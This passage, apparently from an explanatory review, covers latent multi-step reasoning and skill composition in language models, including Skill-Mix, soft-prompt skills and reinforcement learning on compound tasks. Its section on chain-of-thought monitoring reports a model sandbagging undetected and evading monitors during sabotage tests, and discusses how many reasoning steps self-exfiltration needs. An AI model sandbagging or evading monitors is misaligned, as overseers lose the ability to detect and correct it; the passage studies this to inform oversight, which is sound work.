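Both models could have used written reasoning, but the program that recorded their answers reported none. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five steps, even when some facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal and had few questions, and Subramani chose the ones in the table because they were instructive. But Astra was at least as accurate as Sol on all 24. Subramani also made up many of the questions for the test, so the models are unlikely to have memorised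 the answers.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that Astra also followed chains of up to ten lookups without error. GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the same chains. This task tests how well a model follows a chain, but not whether it remembers the facts.

### Did looping make the difference?

Astra's design may explain some of this ability. Fortune (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, described press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its internal results through some of the same layers more than once. The design worried safety experts because the extra reasoning leaves no text for people to read. OpenAI researchers replied that the reports caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the technique.

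Subramani considers looping a plausible cause, because a second pass lets the network retrieve facts from its early layers again. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues make this more credible, although their network had only eight layers and learned invented symbols. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself prevent a model from writing down its reasoning. Reusing layers may reduce the need for written steps, but so does making a model larger. Outsiders can't separate the effects of looping and size in Astra without comparing it with an otherwise identical model that has no loops.

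### What a monitor can read

The question matters for safety because developers often check on AI agents by having a monitor, usually another model, read their chains of thought for signs that they are planning something unauthorised. If a harmful plan has too many steps for an agent to work out inside the network, the agent has to write some of them down, where the monitor can find them. On this argument, weak latent reasoning is good for oversight, and every improvement in it lets agents plan more without writing the plan down.

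In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long people need for tasks that a model can do half of the time without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, this was about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to make complex long-term plans. If the trend continued, the figure would reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

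Astra may already be there. Its figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes, according to the Astra estimate. But Astra got almost everything right on ten of the benchmarks used, so the existing tests could no longer show its limit. The estimate therefore includes ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours, all of which Astra is assumed to fail. Without this assumption, the estimate is two and a half hours. The exact figure means little, but by either method Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.5.

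Balesni and colleagues warn against judging a model's safety by two-fact questions. If they had stopped after the first experiment, they might have concluded that models can't combine facts without writing out their reasoning, and that monitors can therefore rely on the chain of thought. Someone who tested only famous facts might have concluded the opposite, because models can answer many such questions from memory.

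A more basic problem is that trivia questions require a model to retrieve obscure facts from its weights, but the facts that matter for misbehaviour are often in the prompt or easy to recall. Suppose an agent reads in its instructions that reviewers check only the main folder, and in a later message that a forbidden shortcut would save an hour. It doesn't need to remember anything to conclude that it could take the shortcut in another folder. Even Llama 3 8B could combine some pairs of facts when both were in the prompt. Two-fact questions also don't test anything a model works out during training, before anyone has asked it a question.

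The number of steps a harmful action requires is also uncertain. Subramani guesses that a model needs zero to three steps to sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test), but many more to copy itself out of a company's control. If so, oversight could fail for some kinds of misbehaviour long before it fails for others.

Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole situation, by having an agent attempt a harmful task while a monitor reads its reasoning. OpenAI ran such tests before releasing Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's chains of thought gave monitors less information than Sol's, mainly because they were shorter. Astra sandbagged without being caught when told to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage too. In most of these cases OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, so the results measure its ability to evade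 monitors, not how often it would do so unprompted.

OpenAI also found that Astra's greater control over its written reasoning was associated with its greater ability to work without writing any. The company is confident that changes in the model's architecture did not cause this. But when a task required written reasoning, Astra did not seem able to disguise that reasoning as something else. The argument for monitoring written reasoning therefore still seems to hold for such tasks, though Astra can do more without it than Sol could.

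## Using several skills in one answer

Answering a question about Russ's spouse takes the same kind of skill twice, because the model has to recall two facts, but most writing needs several different skills at once. Someone writing to ask a landlord for repairs has to get the law right, anticipate the landlord's excuses and stay polite, often within a single paragraph. People ask chatbots for so many combinations of skills that no training set could contain them all, yet chatbots often answer adequately.

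*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) makes the optimistic argument that a model that gets better at predicting text must also get better at using skills together, even in combinations it has never seen.

### From better prediction to larger sets of skills

The theory starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that gives a model's prediction error for its size. For a family of models called Chinchilla, the law is

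L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 remains however large N and D are, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which word a writer will choose. The other two terms are the excess error. Making both N and D ten times larger roughly halves it.

Arora and Goyal connect excess error with misunderstanding, using the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A model that can't tell whether "they" means the councilmen or the demonstrators will predict the following text badly. To work this out, the model has to resolve a pronoun, follow the word "because" and know something about permits and demonstrations.

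The theory makes three main assumptions:

- Understanding a short text takes a certain number of skills, which nature draws at random from a long list.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a text, and its errors on them closely track its excess error.
- The test texts come from the same distribution as the training texts, so the scaling law applies to them.

A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on texts that need the skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on texts that need both. A low overall error rate doesn't guarantee competence on every skill, because the errors could be concentrated in texts that need a particular one. For example, a model that misunderstands 5% of texts might misunderstand nearly every text that involves irony. Arora and Goyal prove that if texts mix skills at random, a model with a low overall error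 rate can't misunderstand most of the texts for a large share of the skills.

The proof extends from single skills to combinations by joining texts together. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of texts, and a model ten times larger misunderstands 5%. If the texts are joined in random pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10% of the pairs, which is the smaller model's error rate on single texts. The larger model therefore has the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller one has for single skills. A second tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four skills, and a third to sets of eight.

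Suppose there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens handles them well one at a time. Three tenfold increases in training data bring the total to 10 trillion tokens, and a model trained on that much should handle most sets of eight skills. There are more than 10^27 such sets, so most of them can't have appeared in its training data.

The guarantee covers most sets of skills, so any particular set may be an exception. Arora and Goyal point out that it applies only to texts like those in the training data, and that a model may never learn many of the combinations. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the theory doesn't specify what the basic skills are or how they combine in practice. Competence on a pair of skills in this sense is also weaker than being able to compute g(f(x)), because the glued texts are unrelated and a model can get both right without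 applying one skill to the result of the other.

### A test with random sets of skills

Arora and Goyal then helped design a test of the prediction. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. A program picks k skills and one topic at random. The model gets a definition and an example of each skill, and has to show all k skills in a text on the topic of at most k − 1 sentences.

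In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4 had to write three sentences on duelling that contained a metaphor, a self-serving bias, some everyday physics and a statistical syllogism, which is an argument from what is true of most members of a group. It wrote as a duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and his victory as certain as an object's fall to the ground. The duellist says he is nimble, like most duellists of his reputation, and could lose only because of uneven ground. GPT-4 wrote four sentences at first, but corrected the length when asked to check its answer.

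Another model grades each text, with one point per skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. The model under test gets three attempts, of which the best counts. With GPT-4 as the grader, these shares of tasks earned full marks in 2023:

| Number of skills | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 2% |
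| 4 | 52% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 4% | not tested |

Within the Llama 2 family, larger models did better, as the theory predicts. In a stricter version, the researchers removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it. GPT-4's score then fell to 12% for five skills and was 8% for six.

Even these low scores are evidence of new combinations. Let p be the average share of sentences that show a given skill, q the average share that concern a given topic, and n the number of sentences in the training data. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of all combinations that the training data contain is at most

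pᵏ × q × n.

Yu and colleagues estimate that p is at most 0.0144, q at most 0.0022 and n at most 50 billion. If these estimates are right, the training data contain at most 7% of the five-skill combinations, so if GPT-4 succeeds on 12%, at least two fifths of its successes must be on combinations that are not in the training data. With six skills the limit is 0.1%, and nearly all the successes must be on new combinations.

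The five-skill result is fragile because the estimates come from a public collection of text rather than GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. A later estimate for two trillion training tokens puts the limit at 11%, barely below GPT-4's score. The six-skill result has a much larger margin. Both results depend on the assumption that skills occur independently, which the researchers could check only for pairs.

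The choice of grader affects scores even more. Llama 2 7B earned full marks on 53% of two-skill tasks when Llama 2 70B graded them, but on only 5% when GPT-4 graded them. Human graders would not obviously solve this, since five language researchers who tried grading disagreed with one another more than their average disagreed with GPT-4.

### Practice with two and three skills

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) studied this question in small models. They had GPT-4 write Skill-Mix texts and kept 13,957 that earned full marks, each using one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, so other skills, such as logic and common sense, appeared only on their own.

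After fine-tuning on these texts, Llama 2 13B could combine three of the other skills 37% of the time, up from 4%. Mistral 7B went from 8% to 49%. Performance also improved on sets larger than any in the training data, though for Llama it stayed low:

| Skills combined | Llama 2 13B, before → after | Mistral 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% → 37% | 8% → 49% |
| 4 | 1% → 9% | 1% → 26% |
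| 5 | 0% → 2% | 1% → 13% |

The researchers conclude that the models learned a general "meta-skill" of combining skills. This goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only sets of skills no larger than those in the training texts.

In a control experiment, Llama got better at individual literary and rhetorical skills without getting better at combining them. Fine-tuning it only on single-skill texts raised its score for one such skill from 52% to 87%, but its score for two went from 17% to 15%. However, the same training raised Llama's score for pairs of the other skills from 28% to 43%, and also helped Mistral with pairs. Perhaps these models could already combine skills to some extent, and mainly needed to show each one more clearly.

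Texts with more skills were also better training material. Llama reached 11% on four-skill tasks after fine-tuning on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which combined three skills, but only 1% after fine-tuning on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills. Grading with Claude 3 Opus confirmed the overall pattern but produced much higher scores. It gave the fine-tuned Llama 57% on three-skill tasks, where GPT-4 gave 33%.

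### Newer models and stricter tests

These scores are now out of date, and more recent evidence comes from other tests. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built tasks of two to ten steps from a stock of 558 skills. Each step depends on the previous step's answer and needs a skill from a different field than that step did. A task might begin with a mathematical derivation and then use the result to plan a schedule.

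All eight leading commercial models in the study did worse on a skill when it was part of a mixed task than when every step used that skill. The strongest models lost the least, with Claude Opus 4.7 falling from 75.0% to 70.7% and GPT-5.5 from 72.8% to 68.2%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini fell from 29.9% to 19.9%. Scores fell most on planning, where GPT-5.5 dropped from 58.2% to 44.5%. The most common error was continuing to use the previous step's skill and answer format.

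To measure how hard a switch is, He and colleagues define the skill entropy of going from skill a to skill b as

(average accuracy on a and b alone + 0.1) / (accuracy on the pair + 0.1).

If a reference model scores 80% on average on the separate skills and 60% on the pair, the value is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. A value of 1 means switching between the skills doesn't lower the score. The value was highest for switching from planning to extracting information. A field's difficulty by itself is a poor predictor of this value. Models did fairly well on science questions, but they had particular trouble switching to or from science.

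In one respect, these averages overstate the models' ability, because they count correct steps even when the task as a whole fails. On the other hand, part of the drop may come from wrong answers carried into later steps, which would happen even if the models had no trouble switching skills.

Models score lower on tests that require them to do everything at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models up to 12 constraints on a single answer, and a program checked each constraint by fixed rules. The strongest model met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

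This decline can occur even if models have no special difficulty combining constraints, because a model that meets each of seven independent constraints 90% of the time will meet all seven only 48% of the time. But each added constraint reduced compliance with constraints on an answer's structure, which a model has to keep track of while writing, twice as much as compliance with constraints on its wording. Choosing or arranging the constraints differently did not prevent the decline.

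### Skills trained apart

In all these tests, the models had learned the skills in the same network, from texts that often mix them. Developers may prefer to add skills one at a time, without retraining the whole model. One way is to train a soft prompt, which is a short block of lists of numbers like those a transformer makes from its input tokens, except that they don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only the numbers in the block and leaves the model unchanged, so the new skill can't damage old ones.

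In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained one block to shift the digits of a number and another to replace odd digits with 0 and even ones with 1. They trained each block in combination with operations the frozen model already knew, but never with the other block. With both blocks in the prompt, the model could often apply both skills, and did so much better than when given worked examples instead. The method also worked on Skill-Mix, where Llama 3.2 3B learned two forms of argument as separate blocks and often produced texts that used both.

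Training on combinations helped here too. The researchers paired the odd-and-even skill with an operation left out of its training. Accuracy was 36% when the block had been trained only on its own, 60% when it had also been trained in pairs, and 85% when it had been trained in sets of up to three.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* repeated the digit experiment and found that the average over both orders hid a large difference between them. Accuracy was 44% to 90% with the two skills in one order, but only 13% to 14% in the other. The researchers then trained six digit skills on each of four models and tested 27 ordered pairs. They also trained skills for editing the name or the total in a record. The prompt always specified which skills to use and in what order.

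In the example from the first section, the first skill turns 26647378 into 66473782 and the second turns that into 66747328. In the one-call test, the model receives both blocks with the number and must write 66747328 straight away. In the two-call test, it first writes 66473782, and a program passes this to a second call with the other block. Mean accuracy was as follows:

| Model and task | One call | Two calls |
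|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, digits | 6.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, digits | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, digits | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B, digits | 2.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, records | 7.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, records | 1.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, records | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% is low only because one skill failed to train properly. Excluding that training run, the figure is 98.1%. Nearly all the skills were almost perfect alone, so P_A × P_B would predict one-call accuracy close to 100%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the single call, which has less computation and no written intermediate result. But these were not always necessary, since median one-call accuracy was 100% on every model when a digit block ran next to an operation it had appeared with in training.

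One simple cause of failure is that a soft prompt can depend on its distance from the input. When the researchers moved the digits 20 positions further away and put nothing in between, the skill's effect nearly vanished in 63 of 66 cases. They then retrained the soft prompts with random material inserted before the digits. On the smallest Qwen model, all the retrained skills survived an inserted block of random numbers, but most still failed when the block was another trained skill. Median accuracy on the combined task was 0.3%.

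Something about the trained blocks themselves therefore interferes, at least on the two smaller Qwen models. The evidence is weaker for the other two models, where random blocks often did as much damage as trained ones. To find the cause, the researchers copied internal states from successful runs and blocked attention to particular tokens, but they found no common mechanism.

### Equally good blocks that are not interchangeable

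Training the blocks to work together solves the problem only for those particular blocks. On the two smaller Qwen models, the researchers retrained each skill alongside other learned blocks, which they kept frozen. Median accuracy on the combinations rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. They then replaced these frozen blocks with new ones for the same operations, trained separately on different examples. Every replacement was at least 90% accurate alone, but median accuracy on the combinations fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

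Suppose block A shifts digits, and blocks B and B′ both swap neighbouring pairs. Given 66473782, B and B′ will both usually produce 66747328. Testing each block separately therefore doesn't distinguish B from B′, yet A works with B but not with B′. Block A has evidently adapted to something about B besides the swap it performs. This resembles the network that stored "Hay" in one form as an answer but needed it in another form as an input.

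A failed pair can be repaired, but the repair can damage one of the original skills. The researchers adjusted one of the two blocks using eight examples of the combined task. The pair improved, but the adjusted block's median accuracy at its original task fell to between 1% and 23%, depending on the model and the block. When they also trained the block on its original task, which took twice as many examples, that accuracy stayed between 89% and 99%. With even more examples, many pairs became accurate without losing either skill.

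But the repairs barely helped when the second block followed a first block that wasn't used in the repair. On the smallest Qwen model, the researchers repaired the second block of several pairs at once, using 256 examples per pair and rehearsal, and left out one possible first block each time. Accuracy reached 90.4% on the repaired pairs but only 10.4% on pairs with the left-out first block, compared with 5.7% before any repair. The second block probably learned the peculiarities of the first blocks it was trained with instead of a general way to use any earlier result. A separate connecting block, shared by all the pairs, did no better. These tests cover only one set of skills on one small model, so more varied training might still produce a repair that transfers.

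### Skills shown only in the prompt

A user can also teach a model a skill without any training, by putting examples in the prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models this way. An asterisk before two words means the model should replace each with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after them means it should swap them, so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". For "* Rich Humble #", the model should do both and answer "Proud Poor".

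The prompts contained examples of each skill and usually some of the combination. Adding examples of the combination helped, but adding examples of the separate skills usually made the models worse at combining them. When the number of examples for each skill rose from 2 to 30, Llama 13B's accuracy fell by 7.5%, averaged over the tasks. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and tended to choose the one with more examples. The models seem to match a question to examples that look similar, mainly by the symbols, and then apply the operation those examples show.

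Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably help, because models still matched examples to the wrong steps. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote each single-skill example as an incomplete version of the full task, with a marker in place of each missing step, so that the example showed where its skill belonged.

Written instructions can work better than soft prompts. *When Skills Fail to Compose* also tested short documents, each describing one record-editing skill with a procedure and two examples. When the two skills changed different fields, Qwen2.5 7B with the documents did about as well in one call as in two on 16 of 18 pairs, while the soft prompts interfered with each other on all 18. The documents did not help when both skills changed the same total and the order mattered, as in adding and then doubling. The model still did much worse in one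 call on all six such pairs.

Most agents today store their skills as text or code, so the results for documents are more relevant to them. *SkillNet* (2026) reports that leading agents, including some based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, benefit when given the right skills. They do clearly worse when they have to work from a large community library, especially on hard tasks. Part of that loss must come from picking the wrong skills rather than from failing to combine the right ones.

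### Why the results disagree

In 2023, GPT-4 earned full marks on 36% of five-skill tasks in Skill-Mix. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the models with soft prompts averaged at most 7.6% on two-skill tasks in one call. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

The most important factor is probably whether the skills were learned together. Arora and Goyal assume that training texts mix skills at random, and ordinary text largely does. Separately trained soft prompts break this assumption by design, because no training example contains both skills. The same digit blocks worked well with operations they had been trained with, which supports this explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those operations also differed in being part of the frozen model rather than soft prompts.

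The two tasks also combine skills in different ways. In Skill-Mix, a model can use a metaphor in one clause and a syllogism in the next, and neither depends much on the other. In the digit task, the model must apply the second skill to the output of the first, which it has not written down. This difference may explain why Berthon and colleagues succeeded on Skill-Mix with separately trained blocks, and why documents worked for edits to different fields but not for two edits to the same total.

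The Llama 2 results and the mixed tasks of He and colleagues suggest that larger models combine skills better when they learned those skills in ordinary training. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) proposes that a strong model identifies the structure of a set of instructions as it reads them, for example by grouping the rules about format, while a weaker model needs someone to rewrite the prompt. With soft prompts, however, the 7B model did no better in one call than the 0.5B model, though both are small by current standards.

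Differences in grading also widen the gap. A Skill-Mix answer can pass if a lenient judge recognises each skill in the best of three attempts, whereas one wrong digit in 66747328 counts as a failure. But strict grading alone can't explain the soft-prompt results, because scores on the same strict test were nearly 100% over two calls.

### What tests of the parts can certify

The soft-prompt results are a clear reason not to approve a system as safe by testing only its parts. Approving every skill that was highly accurate by itself would have let through 70 of the 72 digit blocks, but all 27 pairs failed on every model when both blocks were used in one call. If an office agent's rule about home addresses and its skill at summarising spreadsheets were two such blocks, the agent could stop following the rule whenever the summarising block was present. None of the experiments tested a safety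 rule, so we don't know how often this would happen.

Testing pairs is more informative but requires many tests. A library of 100 skills has 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 if order matters. Replacing one skill with a better version means retesting 198 of those ordered pairs, because the new version may not work with the other skills. Developers can use a separate call for each skill in a failing pair, or train a model on mixed tasks with reinforcement learning, but they first have to know which combinations fail.

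Combining skills can also be dangerous when it succeeds. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) warns that skills which are each legitimate can lead to harmful behaviour when an agent reuses them more widely than anyone had checked.

In *When Does Composition Compose?*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry propose a way to certify combinations of skills without testing them. They define compositional faithfulness, which measures how closely the way a model internally combines parts matches the true structure of the task. From this they derive a "certifiable safety radius", a guarantee that developers can compute from data about the parts alone. They report supporting results on SCAN, other language benchmarks, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

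The replacement test shows that such a certificate needs more than each block's separate score. Blocks B and B′ both pass the same test alone, but only B works with A. A certificate based only on separate scores would have to treat B and B′ alike, so it would either approve the bad pair or reject the good one. Karuturi and colleagues avoid this objection in principle, because they also measure the model's internal representations, where B and B′ may differ. Their guarantee then depends on the model combining new parts in the same way as the parts used to measure it, and A's behaviour with B′ suggests that this assumption can fail.

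This kind of certificate also depends on knowing the true structure of the task. SCAN has an exact grammar, so researchers can say what "jump twice" should mean. There is no such grammar for combining a privacy rule with a request to summarise an order book for a supplier. A certificate could still help researchers decide which combinations to test first, especially if it predicted the soft-prompt failures correctly. But for an agent with access to customers' addresses, it would be a poor substitute for testing the combinations themselves.

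## Training on single skills and on combined tasks

The separately trained digit blocks in the last section failed when combined with each other, but worked when combined with operations they had been trained alongside. Developers face a similar choice when they train a whole model with reinforcement learning. They can use exercises in single skills, which are easier to set and score, or combined tasks, which are closer to the work they want the model to do. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the two.

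These studies stem from a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything new. The method rewards only answers that the model produces, so critics argue that it merely makes the model's occasional good answers more frequent. Combined tasks are a hard case because, as *Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the model must complete a whole chain of steps in a single attempt before it gets a reward. If a model gets each of four steps right in 10% of attempts, and the steps are independent, it produces the whole chain about once in 10,000 attempts.

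### Invented string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach language models to combine skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another adds the string's mirror image to its end, which turns "tiheas" into "tiheassaehit". Applying the two functions to "tiheass" in the other order gives "tiheasaehit".

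Llama 3.1 8B first learned all 25 functions one at a time. The researchers showed it a function's code, asked what the function returns for a given string, and kept the correct worked answers. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers with the code removed from the prompt, so it had to remember what each function does.

In the second stage, the researchers gave the model only the functions' names. They trained some copies with reinforcement learning on single functions, on pairs, or on a mix of both, with a reward of 1 for the correct final string and 0 for anything else. They trained another copy on pairs by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model answers questions and then trains on its own correct answers. The training pairs used only some of the functions, and the test combined the others.

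The copy that had practised single functions got about 90% of single functions right, but under 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains. The copy that had practised pairs got 64% of the new pairs right. It also got nearly 30% of chains of three and 15% of chains of four right, although it had never practised either. Rejection fine-tuning on pairs reached only 15% on pairs and 2.6% on chains of three.

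The model therefore learned something general about combining functions from practice on pairs, but not enough to combine them reliably. With 90% accuracy per function and independent errors, it would have got 73% of the chains of three right.

The models also failed in different ways. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to chains of three functions. The models without reinforcement learning on pairs ignored the combination in more than half of their answers, for example by working out one function and stopping, and misunderstood how the functions fitted together in more than a third. The model trained on pairs never ignored the combination, and most of its errors came from getting a single function wrong.

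The first stage may have caused part of this problem, because every prompt in it contained just one function. Practice on pairs may then have partly undone a habit of using one function at a time, but a test on a different task suggests that the practice did more. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player has to reach a target using each given number once. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding pairs of string functions raised it to 35%, although neither involved Countdown. A model without the basics failed completely, and even the best model solved only about 6% of four-number puzzles.

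When the original model finds just as many correct answers in a thousand tries as the trained model, critics of reinforcement learning often argue that training has only made those answers more frequent. Yuan and colleagues saw this pattern for single functions and pairs. On chains of five, however, the trained model's lead over the original grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The original model might still solve such chains with far more attempts, but for most purposes a model that succeeds once in many thousands of attempts lacks the skill.

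### Operations on trees and arrays

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by He, Li, Wang and Vitercik, compares the two kinds of practice on standard programming tasks. It represents each task as a dependency graph. Each point in the graph is one use of a skill, and an arrow leads from one point to another if the second needs the first one's output. The graphs come in three levels of difficulty:

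- **One repeated skill:** the model performs the same operation again and again, such as inserting numbers into a list.
- **Several skills in a chain:** it also has to switch between operations, such as inserting and deleting.
- **Branches that merge:** it works out several results separately and then combines them.

One of the tasks uses a binary search tree, which stores numbers at points with up to two branches each. Everything in a point's left branch is smaller than the number at that point, and everything in its right branch is larger. Suppose the model starts with an empty tree and has to insert 5, insert 2, insert 8, delete 2 and insert 3:

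1. The 5 goes at the top.
2. The 2 is smaller than 5, so it goes on the left.
3. The 8 is larger than 5, so it goes on the right.
4. Deleting the 2 leaves the left side empty.
5. The 3 is smaller than 5, so it goes on the left, where the 2 was.

The final tree has 5 at the top, with 3 and 8 below it. If the model fails to delete the 2, it will put the 3 below the 2, so the last insertion follows the rule but still gives the wrong tree.

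The researchers call such a sequence a compound task. An atomic task is a single operation, such as deleting 2 from a tree with 5 at the top and 2 and 8 below it.

For an example with branches, suppose the model has to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in the list −1, 4, 3, −5. It can split the list into halves, whose largest sums are 4 and 3, but the answer is 7, from adding the 4 and 3 on either side of the split. To find it, the model also needs the largest sum that ends at the split and the largest that starts there, and it has to keep the results for the left half while it works on the right.

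He, Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on atomic tasks and another on compound tasks, for the same number of training steps. The reward depended only on the final answer. Training problems ranged in size from 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30.

The two copies were about equally good at single inserts and deletes. Atomic training helped only slightly when the model had to repeat one operation, and gave little or no benefit when it had to switch between two. On tasks with merging branches, the accuracy of the copy with atomic training quickly fell to near zero as the problems grew, although it was almost perfect at each operation alone. Compound training helped at all three levels, but the merging tasks remained hard. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B showed the same asymmetry on chains of inserts and deletes.

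A compound problem contains many operations, so the second copy got more practice per training step. The extra practice can't fully explain the difference, because the first copy was just as good at the individual operations.

Other studies have measured the same asymmetry. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but did not reliably improve accuracy on problems that needed two of them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the first one's answer. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

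Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, measured transfer in both directions. Their models wrote short programs that transform coloured grids, after supervised training on example programs. The researchers added three-step examples to the training data and counted a task as solved if at least one of 64 attempts worked:

| Length of the test tasks | No three-step examples | 250 added | 500 added |
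|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 20.4% | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Three steps | 1.0% | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| Four steps | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

The three-step examples helped clearly with shorter programs but hardly at all with longer ones.

Ma and Anand also found that a two-step task can fail to teach a model to combine skills if a single step gives the same result. For example, flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom is the same as turning it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in their language. Training on two-step programs that had a one-step equivalent led to 0.6% success on new two-step tasks, compared with 18.3% for programs that had none. Equivalent chains like those Pruthi and colleagues found in their tests can evidently make training data less effective too.

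### Why practice on the parts is not enough

He, Li and colleagues explain the asymmetry by two effects. Errors accumulate over a long task, and the task leads the model into intermediate states that atomic practice rarely covers. They combine both effects in one inequality:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on atomic tasks like those it trained on. C is the coverage factor, which measures how well these tasks match the steps of the compound task. Each situation the model might meet, meaning an operation together with its input, has a ratio equal to the number of times it occurs in an average compound task divided by its share of the atomic tasks. C is the largest of these ratios.

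Suppose a job has ten steps, each a different situation, and atomic practice contains all ten equally often. Each situation occurs once per job and makes up a tenth of the practice, so C is 10, and an error rate of 1% on atomic tasks allows a failure rate of at most 10% on jobs. But if one of the situations, such as deleting a number that has two others below it, makes up only 1% of the practice, C is 100, and the same error rate allows the model to fail every job. For example, a model that always gets this deletion wrong and everything else right has an error rate of only 1% on atomic tasks but fails every job.

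Generalizing from compound tasks to atomic ones is easier than the reverse. If a mistake in the first step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that gets 90% of compound tasks right must get at least 90% of the first steps right. Each first step is a single operation, so the same bound holds for atomic tasks that resemble it.

The inequality only sets a lower bound on a model's performance. It also assumes that a model is as reliable at a step inside a longer task as it is at that step alone. The results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that this assumption often fails. If errors had merely accumulated, their model that scored 90% on single functions would have got about 81% of pairs right, but it got less than 25%. On longer chains, it failed mainly by skipping some functions altogether. So a model trained only on parts may also fail to recognize that a task has several parts.

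The same problem may explain why He, Li and colleagues found the asymmetry again in a small trial with software tools. The compound requests needed several tool calls at once, such as looking up the weather in several cities. One city's weather doesn't affect the call for the next, so the model had no difficult intermediate state to track. After training on requests that needed only one call, it may have stopped too early.

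### Countdown and planning ahead

Park and colleagues criticise Yuan and colleagues for treating composition as a chain of skills. They use the Countdown puzzle because it lets them test new combinations separately from longer ones. A solution with four numbers can have any of 96 patterns, such as A + B + C + D or A/(B − C/D). They can make the puzzle longer by using five numbers, or make the combination new at the same length by leaving a pattern out of training.

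They trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers, using about equally many examples of most patterns. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then made 32 attempts at each test puzzle:

| Numbers in the puzzle | At least one attempt correct | Average accuracy | All 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 93% | 82% | 60% |
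| 5 | 68% | 36% | 13% |
| 6 | 41% | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the model solved only 2% of the five-number puzzles even with 32 attempts, so it learned something that helps with longer puzzles. But the last two columns fall much faster than the first. Reporting only the first column would make the model look far more dependable than it is.

To test new combinations, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C from training, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it. On puzzles that called for A/B + C, the original model used it correctly in about 1% of attempts, and the trained model in 55%. Results for the other removed patterns ranged from 70% for A/B + C/D to 0.2% for (A/B + C)/D.

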